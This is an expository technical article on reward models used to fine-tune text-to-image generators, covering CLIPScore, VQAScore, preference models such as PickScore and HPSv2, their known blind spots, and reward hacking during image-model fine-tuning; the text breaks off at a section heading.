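# Reward models for text-to-image fine-tuning: image-text similarity scores and learned human preference

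## Background: image generators, rewards and reward hacking

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller scale, so that its pictures earn a higher score, or reward, from a second model, called a reward model. Some reward models measure how well a picture matches its prompt and are trained without human judgments of generated images. Others predict which of two pictures people would choose. Fine-tuning on either kind can improve a generator, but fine-tuning too hard can ruin it, with the pictures getting worse even as the score keeps rising. The two kinds may fail for different reasons. Researchers can partly investigate this because two widely used preference predictors, PickScore and HPSv2,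 are versions of CLIP, the standard network for matching images with text, that were trained further on human choices.

### From noise to a picture

Most leading generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. Both start from random noise and change it a little at a time. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) begins with the opposite process, which adds random noise to a photograph step by step until nothing of the photograph remains. This process needs no learning. During training, a network receives a partly noised image with its caption and learns to predict the noise in the image. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise it predicts, so coarse structure appears before fine detail.

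Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, the lecture notes for an MIT course, describe the flow version in terms of movement. An image is a list of numbers, about three million for a colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and so it is a single point in a space with that many dimensions. The network supplies a velocity u for every point and every time t between 0 and 1. A program draws a random starting point X(0) and repeats one update with a small step h until t reaches 1:

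X(t + h) = X(t) + h · u(X(t), t)

If training has gone well, the generated images follow the distribution of the training images. Different starting noise leads to a different image. Diffusion samplers can also add fresh randomness at each step, and large systems usually run the process on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end. The stepwise structure is the same in both cases.

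A text encoder (CLIP's, in several well-known generators) converts the prompt into vectors, which the network takes as an extra input at every step. The same noise therefore becomes a dog with one prompt and a teapot with another. Formally, the model samples from p(x | c), the distribution of images x given a prompt c.

### Why likely pictures are not always good ones

This procedure does not measure what people want. Holderrieth and Erives acknowledge that it replaces the subjective question of how good an image is with how likely the image is under the training data. A crooked snapshot with a careless caption is as valid a training example as any other. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) add that the training data are noisy and that their captions differ from the prompts users type. They list the resulting faults, including wrong numbers of objects, attributes that do not match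 the prompt, duplicated or distorted limbs, and styles that most people dislike. In their survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) attribute the wrong counts and colours to the training objective, which concerns likelihood rather than faithfulness to the prompt. The mismatch matters most when the prompt is rare or complicated.

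Practitioners had in fact given up on strict likelihood before they began to fine-tune on rewards. The usual device is classifier-free guidance. At each step the sampler computes one velocity with the prompt and one without it, and combines them as

(1 − w) · u(without prompt) + w · u(with prompt).

With w = 1 the sampler follows the training distribution, and with higher values it exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. Holderrieth and Erives call setting w above 1 a heuristic, since the pictures no longer come from the distribution the model learned, and they justify it by its results. They write that almost every AI-generated image people see relied on a w of 4 or more. Guidance can only amplify what the model already associates with the prompt, and it contains no information about which pictures people like.

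### Rewards and what they stand for

A reward is meant to supply that information. It is a number r(x, c) for an image x and a prompt c, where higher is better. A developer can use it without changing the generator by producing several candidate images for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning changes the generator to raise its average reward over many prompts, usually with a KL penalty that discourages its output from moving too far from the original generator's.

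A reward might measure at least two things that users want. Prompt adherence is whether the image shows what the prompt asks for, including objects, counts, attributes and positions. Visual quality is whether the picture is well made and pleasant to look at. If the prompt asks for four dogs, a beautiful photograph of three fails on adherence, while a picture of four dogs with five legs each has the right count but poorly formed dogs. When Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected human judgments of prompt adherence in *GenEval 2*, they also asked whether the objects were well formed. They didn't need those answers, but asking the question helped annotators judge adherence separately from quality.

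Among current systems, the model that follows prompts most closely may not make the most attractive pictures. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote 801 very hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose faces sum to 131. The best dedicated image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every hard constraint in 23.9% of the tasks they could score. GPT-6 Astra, a coding model that draws by writing a web page, did so in 40.5%, but its pictures were less pleasing. A reward that measured only adherence would rank the coding model first.

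Similarity scores come from networks trained to match images with text. The usual choice is CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Its training pushes the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. CLIPScore is a reward computed from the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's, which measures the angle between them. Developers can compute it for any prompt without collecting new data. But CLIP was trained only to match captions with images, so a high score is evidence that an image is relevant to the prompt, and only indirect evidence that the image is good.

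Preference models start from a similar pretrained network and add training on human choices between images made for the same prompt. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on about 137,000 comparisons, and they describe it as the first general-purpose model of this kind. PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) were trained on other sets of human choices. People choose between whole pictures, so the resulting score combines aesthetics, realism and prompt adherence into one number, as Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) point out in *GenEval*. A developer who sees the score rise therefore can't tell which of the three improved.

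Both kinds of score are proxies for human judgment, which nobody can collect for every image in a training run. When Xu and colleagues had people rank six generators by eye, Stable Diffusion 1.4 came fourth, although it had the highest average CLIP score. People also disagree about which images are better. ImageReward's annotators agreed with one another 65.3% of the time, so the "true" reward has to mean something like the typical verdict of many people.

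### Reward hacking

A proxy reward can be good enough for comparing images and still be a bad target to maximise. *Reward hacking* happens when maximising the reward makes the images worse by the standard it was meant to represent. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) similarly defines it as scores increasing while people judge the images to be of lower quality.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a stricter version for machine learning in general. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and J(π, R) for the average true reward of a generator π. Their definition has two conditions. On outputs of the original generator π₀, the proxy and the true reward must correlate positively. And a generator π that maximises the proxy must end up with

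J(π, R) < J(π₀, R),

that is, worse than where it started. The first condition rules out silly cases. Someone who maximises −R will certainly lower R, but −R was never a plausible stand-in for it. The second rules out mere disappointment, since a mediocre result that still beats the original generator does not count. The definition also locates the weak point. The correlation need only hold for pictures that the original generator tends to make, and fine-tuning moves the generator towards pictures it seldom made, where the developer has no evidence that the correlation survives.

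Image researchers usually define reward hacking more loosely. If fine-tuning improves pictures for a while and then makes them worse, most would call the later stage reward hacking even if the last pictures are still better than the first. This looser definition is more practical, but it is still useful to compare the results with the original generator's. In a typical case, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, used HPS as the reward to fine-tune Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token instead of by denoising. People tend to like vivid colour, and HPS is higher for vivid pictures. As the reward rose, the backgrounds became more vibrant until the images were over-saturated and unrealistic, and the model rendered the requested objects and positions less accurately. This is reward hacking in the looser sense. But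 on WISE, a separate benchmark that Hong and colleagues ran, the HPS-trained model scored higher than the original on both realism (0.45 against 0.36) and consistency with the prompt. Unless the benchmark's own judge is at fault, the strict definition does not clearly apply.

Reward hacking differs from ordinary training failure, in which the reward normally falls along with everything else. If a learning rate is too high and the generator starts to produce static, for example, the developer sees the reward drop and notices at once. Hong and colleagues cut off their HPS curves at about 1,200 steps because the metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. If the reward falls too, that collapse is a training failure, and the reward hacking is in the earlier part, where the curve the developer was watching looked healthy.

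A deliberate trade of one quality for another is harder to separate from reward hacking, because both can produce the same pictures. Hong and colleagues also trained with a reward from an object detector, a network that locates and names the things in an image. The generator drifted towards plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle, and its aesthetic scores fell. They count this sort of decline in other metrics as a direct sign of reward hacking. That seems too quick, because the verdict depends on what the reward was supposed to represent, and a developer who wanted countable objects and did not mind dull backgrounds got what they wanted. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with less room for argument, since anyone who asks for a storefront bearing a given word also wants a believable storefront. When a generator was rewarded for legible text on prompts like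 this, standard fine-tuning produced noisy images with blurry backgrounds and visible artifacts.

### Checking the pictures by other means

Deciding such cases requires a measure other than the reward. The usual measure of prompt adherence is GenEval, a benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 553 template-based prompts in six tasks: one object, two objects, counting up to four, colour, relative position, and two objects with a different colour each. An object detector finds the objects in each image. The evaluation program then counts them, compares the centres of their bounding boxes to check positions, and passes each object, with its background greyed out, to CLIP to identify the colour. An image is marked correct only if it passes every check, and the overall score is the average over the six tasks. In the original study, GenEval's results matched human annotators'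 judgements on 83% of images, while the annotators agreed with one another on 88%.

That agreement has not lasted. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 new annotations and found that GenEval was within about three points of human scores for the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, ten points too low for the 2024 model Flux.1-dev, and 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which people scored at 93.1%. An audit in *EPIC* (2026) also suggests that GenEval rejects too many good images. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and passed 190 of them, though an audit of rejected images cannot show how many bad ones GenEval passed. The best generators have now nearly saturated the benchmark, but it remains common in studies of reward fine-tuning, where a gain of two or three points on a recent generator deserves some suspicion. A loss does too, because Ghosh and colleagues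 found the detector less accurate on clip art and other simplified styles, so a reward that changes the style of the pictures might lower the GenEval score without changing what they show. The colour check uses CLIP, so it is not fully independent of a CLIP-based reward. GenEval does not measure visual quality.

Newer evaluations use vision-language models, which are language models that can answer questions about images. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, ask one "Is this a good image of: c?", with the prompt in place of c, and use the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. Narrow questions work better than broad ones. Kamath and colleagues ask about each object, attribute and relation separately and combine the answers. Hu and colleagues got 94.7% agreement with people on easy yes-or-no questions, but they do not trust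 such a model to count eight blue caps at once, so they have it check a box drawn around each cap.

Any of these measures can serve as a held-out score, as long as the developer uses it only to check the result and not as the reward. If the held-out score falls while the reward rises, that is a warning sign of reward hacking. If both rise, that is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because the held-out score is also a proxy and may share the reward's blind spots. This is most plausible when both were developed from the same network, as PickScore and HPSv2 were.

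## How an image-text similarity score works and what it misses

What a similarity score can detect depends largely on the task that CLIP learned in training.

### Contrastive training

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP to match images with their captions, a task known as contrastive training, using 400 million image-caption pairs they gathered from the internet. They had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write many different things beside a picture. A simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order, learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet (a standard set of labelled photographs) three times as fast. Switching from predicting words to matching whole captions with images made training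 another four times more efficient.

Each training step starts with a batch of N pairs, and CLIP's batches were very large, with N = 32,768. The image encoder turns every image into a vector v, and the text encoder turns every caption into a vector t. The training program then computes the cosine for each of the N² possible combinations:

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths ‖v‖ and ‖t‖ means that only direction counts. For image j, the program converts the cosines with all N captions into probabilities:

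p(caption k | image j) = exp(s · cos(v_j, t_k)) / Σ_m exp(s · cos(v_j, t_m))

The loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to its true caption. The program computes the same loss in the other direction, from each caption to all the images, and averages the two. Lowering the loss raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers the similarity of the N² − N mismatched pairs.

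The scale s is a single number that CLIP learns in training, and the researchers capped it at 100 to keep training stable. At 100, a caption with a cosine of 0.30 is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as a caption with a cosine of 0.25. The true caption can therefore be much more probable than the others even if its vector points well away from the image's. The loss depends on the differences between cosines and doesn't require a perfect match to have a cosine near 1.

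### From cosine to CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a metric:

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(v, t), 0)

CLIPScore reports observed cosines from about 0 to 0.4, with none negative, and multiplies them by 2.5 to stretch the range to roughly 0 to 1. The multiplier doesn't affect which image ranks higher, and many image researchers report the plain cosine under the same name. The score is also fast to compute, at about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card.

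CLIPScore was designed to grade captions for a fixed image, but developers of image generators use it to grade images for a fixed prompt. In one of its original tests, people had chosen the better of two captions for an image. When both captions were human-written and one was wrong, CLIPScore picked the right one 99.3% of the time. When both were human-written and correct, it agreed with the majority only 56.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The best of the older metrics, which compare a caption with several human-written references, managed about 65%. CLIPScore is thus very good at telling whether an image and a text are about the same thing, but weak at ranking two acceptable matches. Modern generators seldom get the subject of a simple prompt wrong, so their developers mostly need a metric that can rank acceptable matches.

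### What matching gives no reason to learn

During training, a network has to pick the caption for a photograph of a horse eating grass out of a batch of 32,768. The words "horse" and "grass" are usually enough, because hardly any batch also contains "the grass is eating the horse". *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) argues that a network can therefore do well at this task by treating a caption as a bag of words, without representing word order or which adjective belongs to which noun.

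They tested this on more than 50,000 cases. In one task, the network chooses between a correct caption and one with its adjectives swapped, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP was right 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 63% when the swap reversed a relation, as in the example of the horse and the grass. To find out why ordinary benchmarks had missed the problem, the researchers shuffled the words of every caption in two standard matching datasets. Most networks still matched images with captions almost as well as before, so a network can do well at the task CLIP trained on without using word order.

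That doesn't prove that the training task causes the defect, but a further experiment makes it more likely. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included very similar images and captions with their nouns, adjectives or phrases swapped. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes, with little loss on other tasks. On a test with one correct caption and four scrambled ones, it rose from 46% to 86%. This last gain probably overstates the improvement, since many scrambled captions are bad English and a text encoder could learn to reject them without using the image. The smaller gain on attributes is better evidence, and it suggests that harder training examples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

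*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) calls the missing ability binding, which means linking attributes to the right objects. The paper attributes the failure to the comparison between image and text, not to either one alone. A caption's vector can encode which object is red without that information affecting the cosine similarity.

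Counting suffers for a similar reason. Few training batches contain two captions that differ only in a number, and many captions for a picture of five eggs just mention eggs. The usual test is Winoground, a set of 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different arrangement. A score passes an example only if it is higher for the right caption with each image and for the right image with each caption. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIPScore passed 7.8% of all examples and the same share of those that involve counting. People pass 85.5%, and random scores would pass 16.7%. A score can do worse than chance if it tends to be higher for one of the two images regardless of the caption, because an example always fails when the same image scores higher with both captions.

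PickScore passed 6.8% and HPSv2 4.0%. Training on human choices had not given them the missing ability. This is not very surprising, because two images that people compare for one prompt seldom differ only in who is doing what to whom.

The score also misses visual quality, because captions mostly describe what is in a picture. A blurred photograph of a dog on a beach has to match "a dog on a beach" just as a sharp one does. CLIP may well learn what "blurry" looks like from captions that use the word, but an ordinary prompt doesn't mention blur. Some defects may also be lost before the image is compared with the text. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into 49 patches and summarises it in 512 numbers. Shrinking a 1024 by 1024 pixel image to fit leaves about 5% of its pixels, so a malformed hand in the background could easily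 disappear.

### Matching scores and yes-or-no questions

CLIP encodes the image and the prompt separately and compares them only in the final cosine. BLIP, another pretrained image-text model, offers two scores. Its contrastive score works like CLIP's. For its matching score, the text part of the network uses features from different regions of the image while it processes the prompt, and a classifier then outputs the probability that the image and prompt match. BLIP's training also includes mismatched pairs chosen for their high similarity. The matching score is slower to compute because every combination of image and prompt has to go through the network together, whereas CLIP can compute each vector once and reuse it.

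In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests, BLIP got 88% of the attribute swaps right, compared with 62% for CLIP. But it averaged 56% on relations expressed by verbs, and it gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. Mixing image and text features earlier evidently helps a model bind attributes to objects, but does not guarantee that it is sensitive to word order.

VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, drops matching altogether. It inserts the prompt into a fixed question, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." A vision-language model takes the image and the question as input, and the score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as its answer:

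VQAScore(v, t) = P("Yes" | v, question(t))

The probability of "Yes" matters more than the answer itself, because a model biased toward "Yes" can still give a higher probability to the better of two images. Lin and colleagues found that one such model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "Yes" to 80% of a set of questions whose right answer was "No".

VQAScore passed 46.0% of Winoground's examples, and 54.9% of those that involve counting, when it used a model that Lin and colleagues built for it. That model uses a CLIP image encoder but keeps separate features for the parts of the image instead of one summary vector, and a language model processes these features together with the question. CLIP's image encoder must therefore retain a good deal of information that CLIPScore does not use, which fits Koishigarina and colleagues' diagnosis.

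VQAScore also improves when it runs on a better vision-language model. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) reran it on Qwen3.5-27B, and it passed 75.5% of Winoground. They also compared scores with human ratings of how well images match their prompts, using GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 difficult prompts that Lin and colleagues wrote with graphic designers. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.17 for CLIPScore, 0.27 for a score from BLIP's successor, 0.34 for ImageReward and 0.35 for PickScore. VQAScore reached 0.55 with its original model and 0.70 with Qwen3.5-27B. The comparison is a little unfair to ImageReward and PickScore, the two preference models, because their scores also reflect how good an image looks, while the raters judged only the match.

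VQAScore relies on a single question about the whole prompt, so a small error can go undetected when the prompt is long. Ramos and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.72 by averaging VQAScore with the answers to separate questions about each detail. Lin and colleagues state that VQAScore does not assess aesthetics. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, used it as a reward, but they scored a stock of generated images in advance. They judged that differentiating through a reward model of that size would take too much computation. CLIP's cosine is practical to differentiate through, which helps explain why researchers kept using it as a reward after better measures of prompt adherence had appeared.

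### Does similarity penalise rich images?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that similarity scores not only miss things, as described so far, but also penalize good images for containing more than the prompt mentions.

Cosine similarity can give the same score to a faithful but busy picture and to one that leaves out half the prompt. Suppose that vectors have three components, standing for a dog, a beach and a kite, and that the prompt "a dog on a beach" has the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). An image with the same vector has a cosine of 1. Adding a kite without changing the dog or the beach makes the image vector (0.6, 0.8, 0.75). Its dot product with the prompt is still 1, but its length grows from 1 to 1.25, so the cosine falls to 1/1.25 = 0.8. A more prominent kite, with a third component of 1.33, lowers the cosine to 0.6. An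 image of the dog with no beach, (0.6, 0, 0), also scores 0.6.

Ba and colleagues put the point in terms of information. They divide the information in an image v into I(v; t), the part it shares with the text t, and I(v|t), everything the text leaves open, such as texture, atmosphere and background. Then they propose

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) · [I(v; t) + I(v|t)] ).

A weak generator improves by getting more of the prompt right, so I(v; t) grows quickly and the score rises. Once a generator shows everything the prompt asks for, further improvement mostly adds to I(v|t), which appears only in the denominator, so the score falls. On this account, a similarity reward should help an old generator like Stable Diffusion 1.5 but push a recent one towards plain images. The paper's attempt to fine-tune a recent generator on CLIP collapsed, so it did not test that prediction.

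The formula illustrates the worked example well, but it is not a derivation. Ba and colleagues do not show that the lengths and overlaps of the learned vectors correspond to amounts of information, and CLIP's training does not ensure that they do. The formula's numerator denotes mutual information, which is ordinarily a property of a whole distribution of images and texts, whereas a CLIP score belongs to one pair. I(v|t) includes film grain and random speckle as well as beautiful backgrounds, so the formula would penalise all of them alike.

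The contrastive loss points to a somewhat different quantity. If the encoders could represent any function at all, the loss would be lowest when the scaled cosine equalled

log [ p(v, t) / (p(v) · p(t)) ]

plus a constant. The ratio compares how often this image and this caption occur together with how often they would by chance. It can also be written p(t|v) / p(t), where p(t|v) is the probability that someone captioning the image would write exactly this text. A person captioning the busier photograph is more likely to mention the kite, so p("a dog on a beach" | v) is lower and there is still a penalty. But better light or finer fur would change the caption very little. If this reading is right, CLIP marks down additions that people would name and is close to indifferent to good workmanship.

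Ba and colleagues support their claim with triplets of images that are supposed to rise in quality. The first two are the rejected and the chosen image for a prompt in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices between generated images. For the third, language models added details of style and setting to the prompt, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated an image from the expanded version. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the supposedly better image higher.

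| Scoring model | Chosen above rejected | Richest above chosen | Richest above rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| BLIP, contrastive score | 63.3 | 48.4 | 60.3 |
| BLIP, matching score | 63.9 | 58.3 | 68.0 |
| ImageReward | 64.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 |
| Aesthetic Score (image only) | 50.9 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

CLIP scored the richest image above the middle one 52.8% of the time. That is poor, but a consistent penalty on richer images would have pushed the rate well below 50%. Ba and colleagues say that preference models built on CLIP and BLIP inherit the flaw. ImageReward's results fit that account much better than PickScore's, which favoured the richest image in 75.4% of cases.

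The triplets cannot separate the effect of added detail from the effect of the generator, because the richest image always comes from a different and generally stronger generator than the other two. CLIP's score may rise because Stable Diffusion 3.5 follows the prompt well and fall again because of the extra detail. PickScore may be responding only to a better-made picture. The image-only Aesthetic Score was no better than chance at predicting which Pick-a-Pic image people had chosen, yet it picked out the richest image 77.8% of the time. Rewards that Ba and colleagues trained on such triplets did so every time, which suggests that the richest image is easy to recognise by its style. People did not rank the richest image against the other two, so its place at the top is an assumption, although experts checked a sample and found that 95% of the images met the requirements.

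In a second experiment, which removes the difference in generators, Ba and colleagues gave six generators 800 short prompts and expanded versions of the same prompts. For every generator, the images from expanded prompts had lower average scores on CLIP, BLIP's matching score, ImageReward, HPS and PickScore, but higher Aesthetic Scores. So the preference models do share the tendency, though it is slight in PickScore. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the average PickScore fell from 21.95 to 21.85, and a gap of 0.1 between two images corresponds to a predicted preference of about 52 to 48. Part of the drop may also be justified. BLIP's matching score fell most for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the six, which could well have failed to depict the original subject when given a long prompt.

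The gap between CLIP and PickScore in the table needs another explanation, since both scored the same images. PickScore has CLIP's two encoders and computes the same cosine, so the formula alone cannot explain why CLIP stays near 50%. Further training can change the prompt's vector as well as the image's. If training on human choices shifted the vector for "a dog on a beach" to (0.6, 0.8, 0.5), with the third component now representing rich detail in general, the plain image would score 0.89 and the detailed one 0.98. The same shift would apply to prompts where nobody wanted the extra detail.

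## How a preference model is trained, and what it gains and loses

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's scoring formula. Their developers changed only the weights, using records of which pictures people chose.

### From a choice to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt c, two images for that prompt, and a record of which one somebody chose. Nobody gives either image a mark. Fine-tuning a generator nevertheless requires a mark r(x, c) for every picture it makes. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference between two scores:

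P(x_w chosen over x_l | c) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If x_w is the image the person chose, the loss for the example is −log P, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

Suppose that CLIP gives two pictures of a lighthouse cosines of 0.31 and 0.30. Multiplying by CLIP's scale of about 100 gives scores of 31 and 30, so the predicted probability that a person chooses the first picture is 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person does choose it, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they choose the other. The slope of the loss with respect to the lead, which is the first score minus the second, has size 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. That size is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising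 one, and it is almost zero when the model already predicted the choice with near certainty, so such an example barely changes the scores. If 70% of people prefer the first picture, the slopes average to zero at a lead of 0.85, since σ(0.85) = 0.70.

Training a CLIP-based preference model involves a small change to CLIP's original formula. In its original training, CLIP assigned probabilities to thousands of captions for one image, while the preference model assigns them to two images for one prompt.

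The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two images in a pair. Both images have the same prompt, so a model could add 5 points to every image for any prompt that mentions a cat without changing the loss. Scores for different prompts are therefore not strictly comparable. This training also does not directly teach a model which of two prompts fits a given image better.

### Four models and the choices behind them

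Xu and colleagues took the prompts for ImageReward from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts and the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from them. Annotators recruited through a data-labelling company rated four to nine images per prompt for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked them. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs. ImageReward uses BLIP, which combines image and text features, and a small added network turns the result into one number. When trained on the same set of about 8,000 prompts, BLIP correctly predicted 65.1% of held-out choices and CLIP 63.0%. BLIP matched CLIP's figure with only 1,000 prompts. The model overfitted quickly, and Xu and colleagues got their best results by freezing 70% of its transformer layers.

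PickScore was trained on choices made by people who wanted the images for themselves. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free web app in which a user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one. In the training loss, a tie counts as half a choice for each image. Some users stayed with one prompt for a long time, so the researchers gave each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred. They fine-tuned a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, in less than an hour on eight graphics cards.

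Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, started from the same ViT-H/14 network but hired 57 people to supply and check the choices. For each of 107,515 prompts, one annotator ranked four images, which gives six pairs. The images came from four generators and, for some prompts, from a collection of real photographs. Many DiffusionDB prompts end in strings of style words such as "artstation", so Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite them as plain sentences. They told annotators to rank an image higher if it was more attractive and realistic, or if the other was badly distorted, even when the other fit the prompt better. HPSv2 was therefore trained on some choices that went against prompt adherence. In one of the paper's examples, for a prompt asking for a cat with two horns, a well-made cat with elf ears ranks above a blurry, malformed one.

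*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) changes both the data and the network. It adds images from newer generators, 57,759 high-quality photographs, and choices that users of the image service Midjourney made among their own results. For the rest of the new data, between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and only pairs with very strong agreement were used for training. The network is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters and new output layers that produce a mean and a spread for each score. The predicted probability averages σ over both images' possible scores, which reduces the effect of doubtful labels.

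| Model | Starting network | How it computes the score | Who made the choices | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | New output layers on mixed features | Annotators from a labelling company | 136,892 |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP's scaled cosine | Users of a web app | 583,747 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | CLIP's scaled cosine | 57 hired annotators and checkers | 645,090 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | New output layers on mixed features | Annotators and Midjourney users | 1.17 million |

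The figures for PickScore and HPSv2 cover only training data, while ImageReward's also includes its test pairs. Ma and colleagues say they collected 1.17 million comparisons but elsewhere give the number of training pairs as 1.5 million.

Wu and colleagues trained CLIP to predict human choices by changing its weights but not its formula. Before this training, ViT-H/14 agreed with 65.1% of the choices in their test set. The trained version, HPSv2, agrees with 83.3%, though this figure is slightly inflated because they tuned the training settings on the same test set. Accuracy still reached 78.4% when they froze every layer of the image encoder, so most of the improvement did not require new image features. CLIP's image vectors already contained a good deal of information about which pictures people like, and training turned the prompt vectors towards it. A shift like this could explain why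 PickScore favours richly detailed images when CLIP does not. Freezing the text encoder instead lowered accuracy only to 82.9%, so the image encoder can also learn these preferences.

It is harder to say how much the architecture limits a preference model. Ma and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-H/14 on their data under the conditions they used for HPSv3, and it predicted 63.5% of the choices in their test set, against 76.9% for HPSv3. But PickScore, which has the same architecture and was trained on none of that data, reached 65.6% on the same test. The training conditions probably suited CLIP badly, in which case the 13-point gap exaggerates what the larger network contributes. Using a vision-language model was not enough to produce most of the gain. A version of HPSv3 with two billion parameters reached only 66.3%, and on ImageReward's test set it did worse than the retrained CLIP, at 57.9%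 against 62.4%. The treatment of doubtful labels added only 0.6 points on Ma and colleagues' test.

### What the training gains

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) made an early independent comparison in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. Their benchmark, TIA2, contains 27,500 images made by Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three annotators labelled every image good or bad, mainly according to whether it matched the prompt. The researchers measured how well each score agreed with these labels by AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1.

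On the 100 general prompts, CLIP scored 0.671 and BLIP-2 (the successor to BLIP) 0.683, while ImageReward scored 0.761 and PickScore 0.747. The preference models also did better on simple prompts about numbers of objects (CLIP 0.595, ImageReward 0.657, PickScore 0.731). On prompts that combined two objects, such as a deer and a truck, the gap between CLIP and PickScore was smaller (0.717 and 0.785). In 2024 these results were good evidence that training on human choices made a model better at evaluating images, even when the task was mostly to check whether the image matched the prompt.

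Kim and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence about what the training itself contributed. They tested the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which divides an image into 49 patches, whereas PickScore's ViT-H/14 divides it into 256 and processes them with a much larger network. Some of PickScore's lead must be due to size. The general prompts also came partly from ImageReward's and PickScore's own datasets, and every image came from one model that is now several generations old.

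PickScore still improves substantially on the right version of CLIP, the original ViT-H/14. On held-out choices from the web app, Kirstain and colleagues measured 60.8% for the original network and 70.5% for PickScore. Their scoring gives half a point in some cases involving ties, so guessing earns 56.8%, only four points less than the original network. Friends and colleagues of the researchers, who saw the prompts but had not written them, scored 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but they point out that these people did not know what the original user had in mind. PickScore also had a considerable advantage over them because it was trained on more than half a million choices by users of the same app.

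The gain shrinks when a model is tested on the choices of people it wasn't trained on. On ImageReward's test set, PickScore improves on ViT-H/14 by 4.5 points (61.6% against 57.1%), less than half its gain on its own data. HPSv2 improves on ViT-H/14 by 18.2 points on its own test set, but by only 8.6 on ImageReward's and 3 on PickScore's. So part of what each model learned is specific to a particular group of people, their prompts and the generators of the time. The remaining gain is still useful, especially on recent images. On Ma and colleagues' test set, which includes current generators and good photographs, the original CLIP picked the preferred image 48.6% of the time, slightly below chance, while PickScore and HPSv2 each picked it about 65% of the time.

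### Testing the prompt instead of the picture

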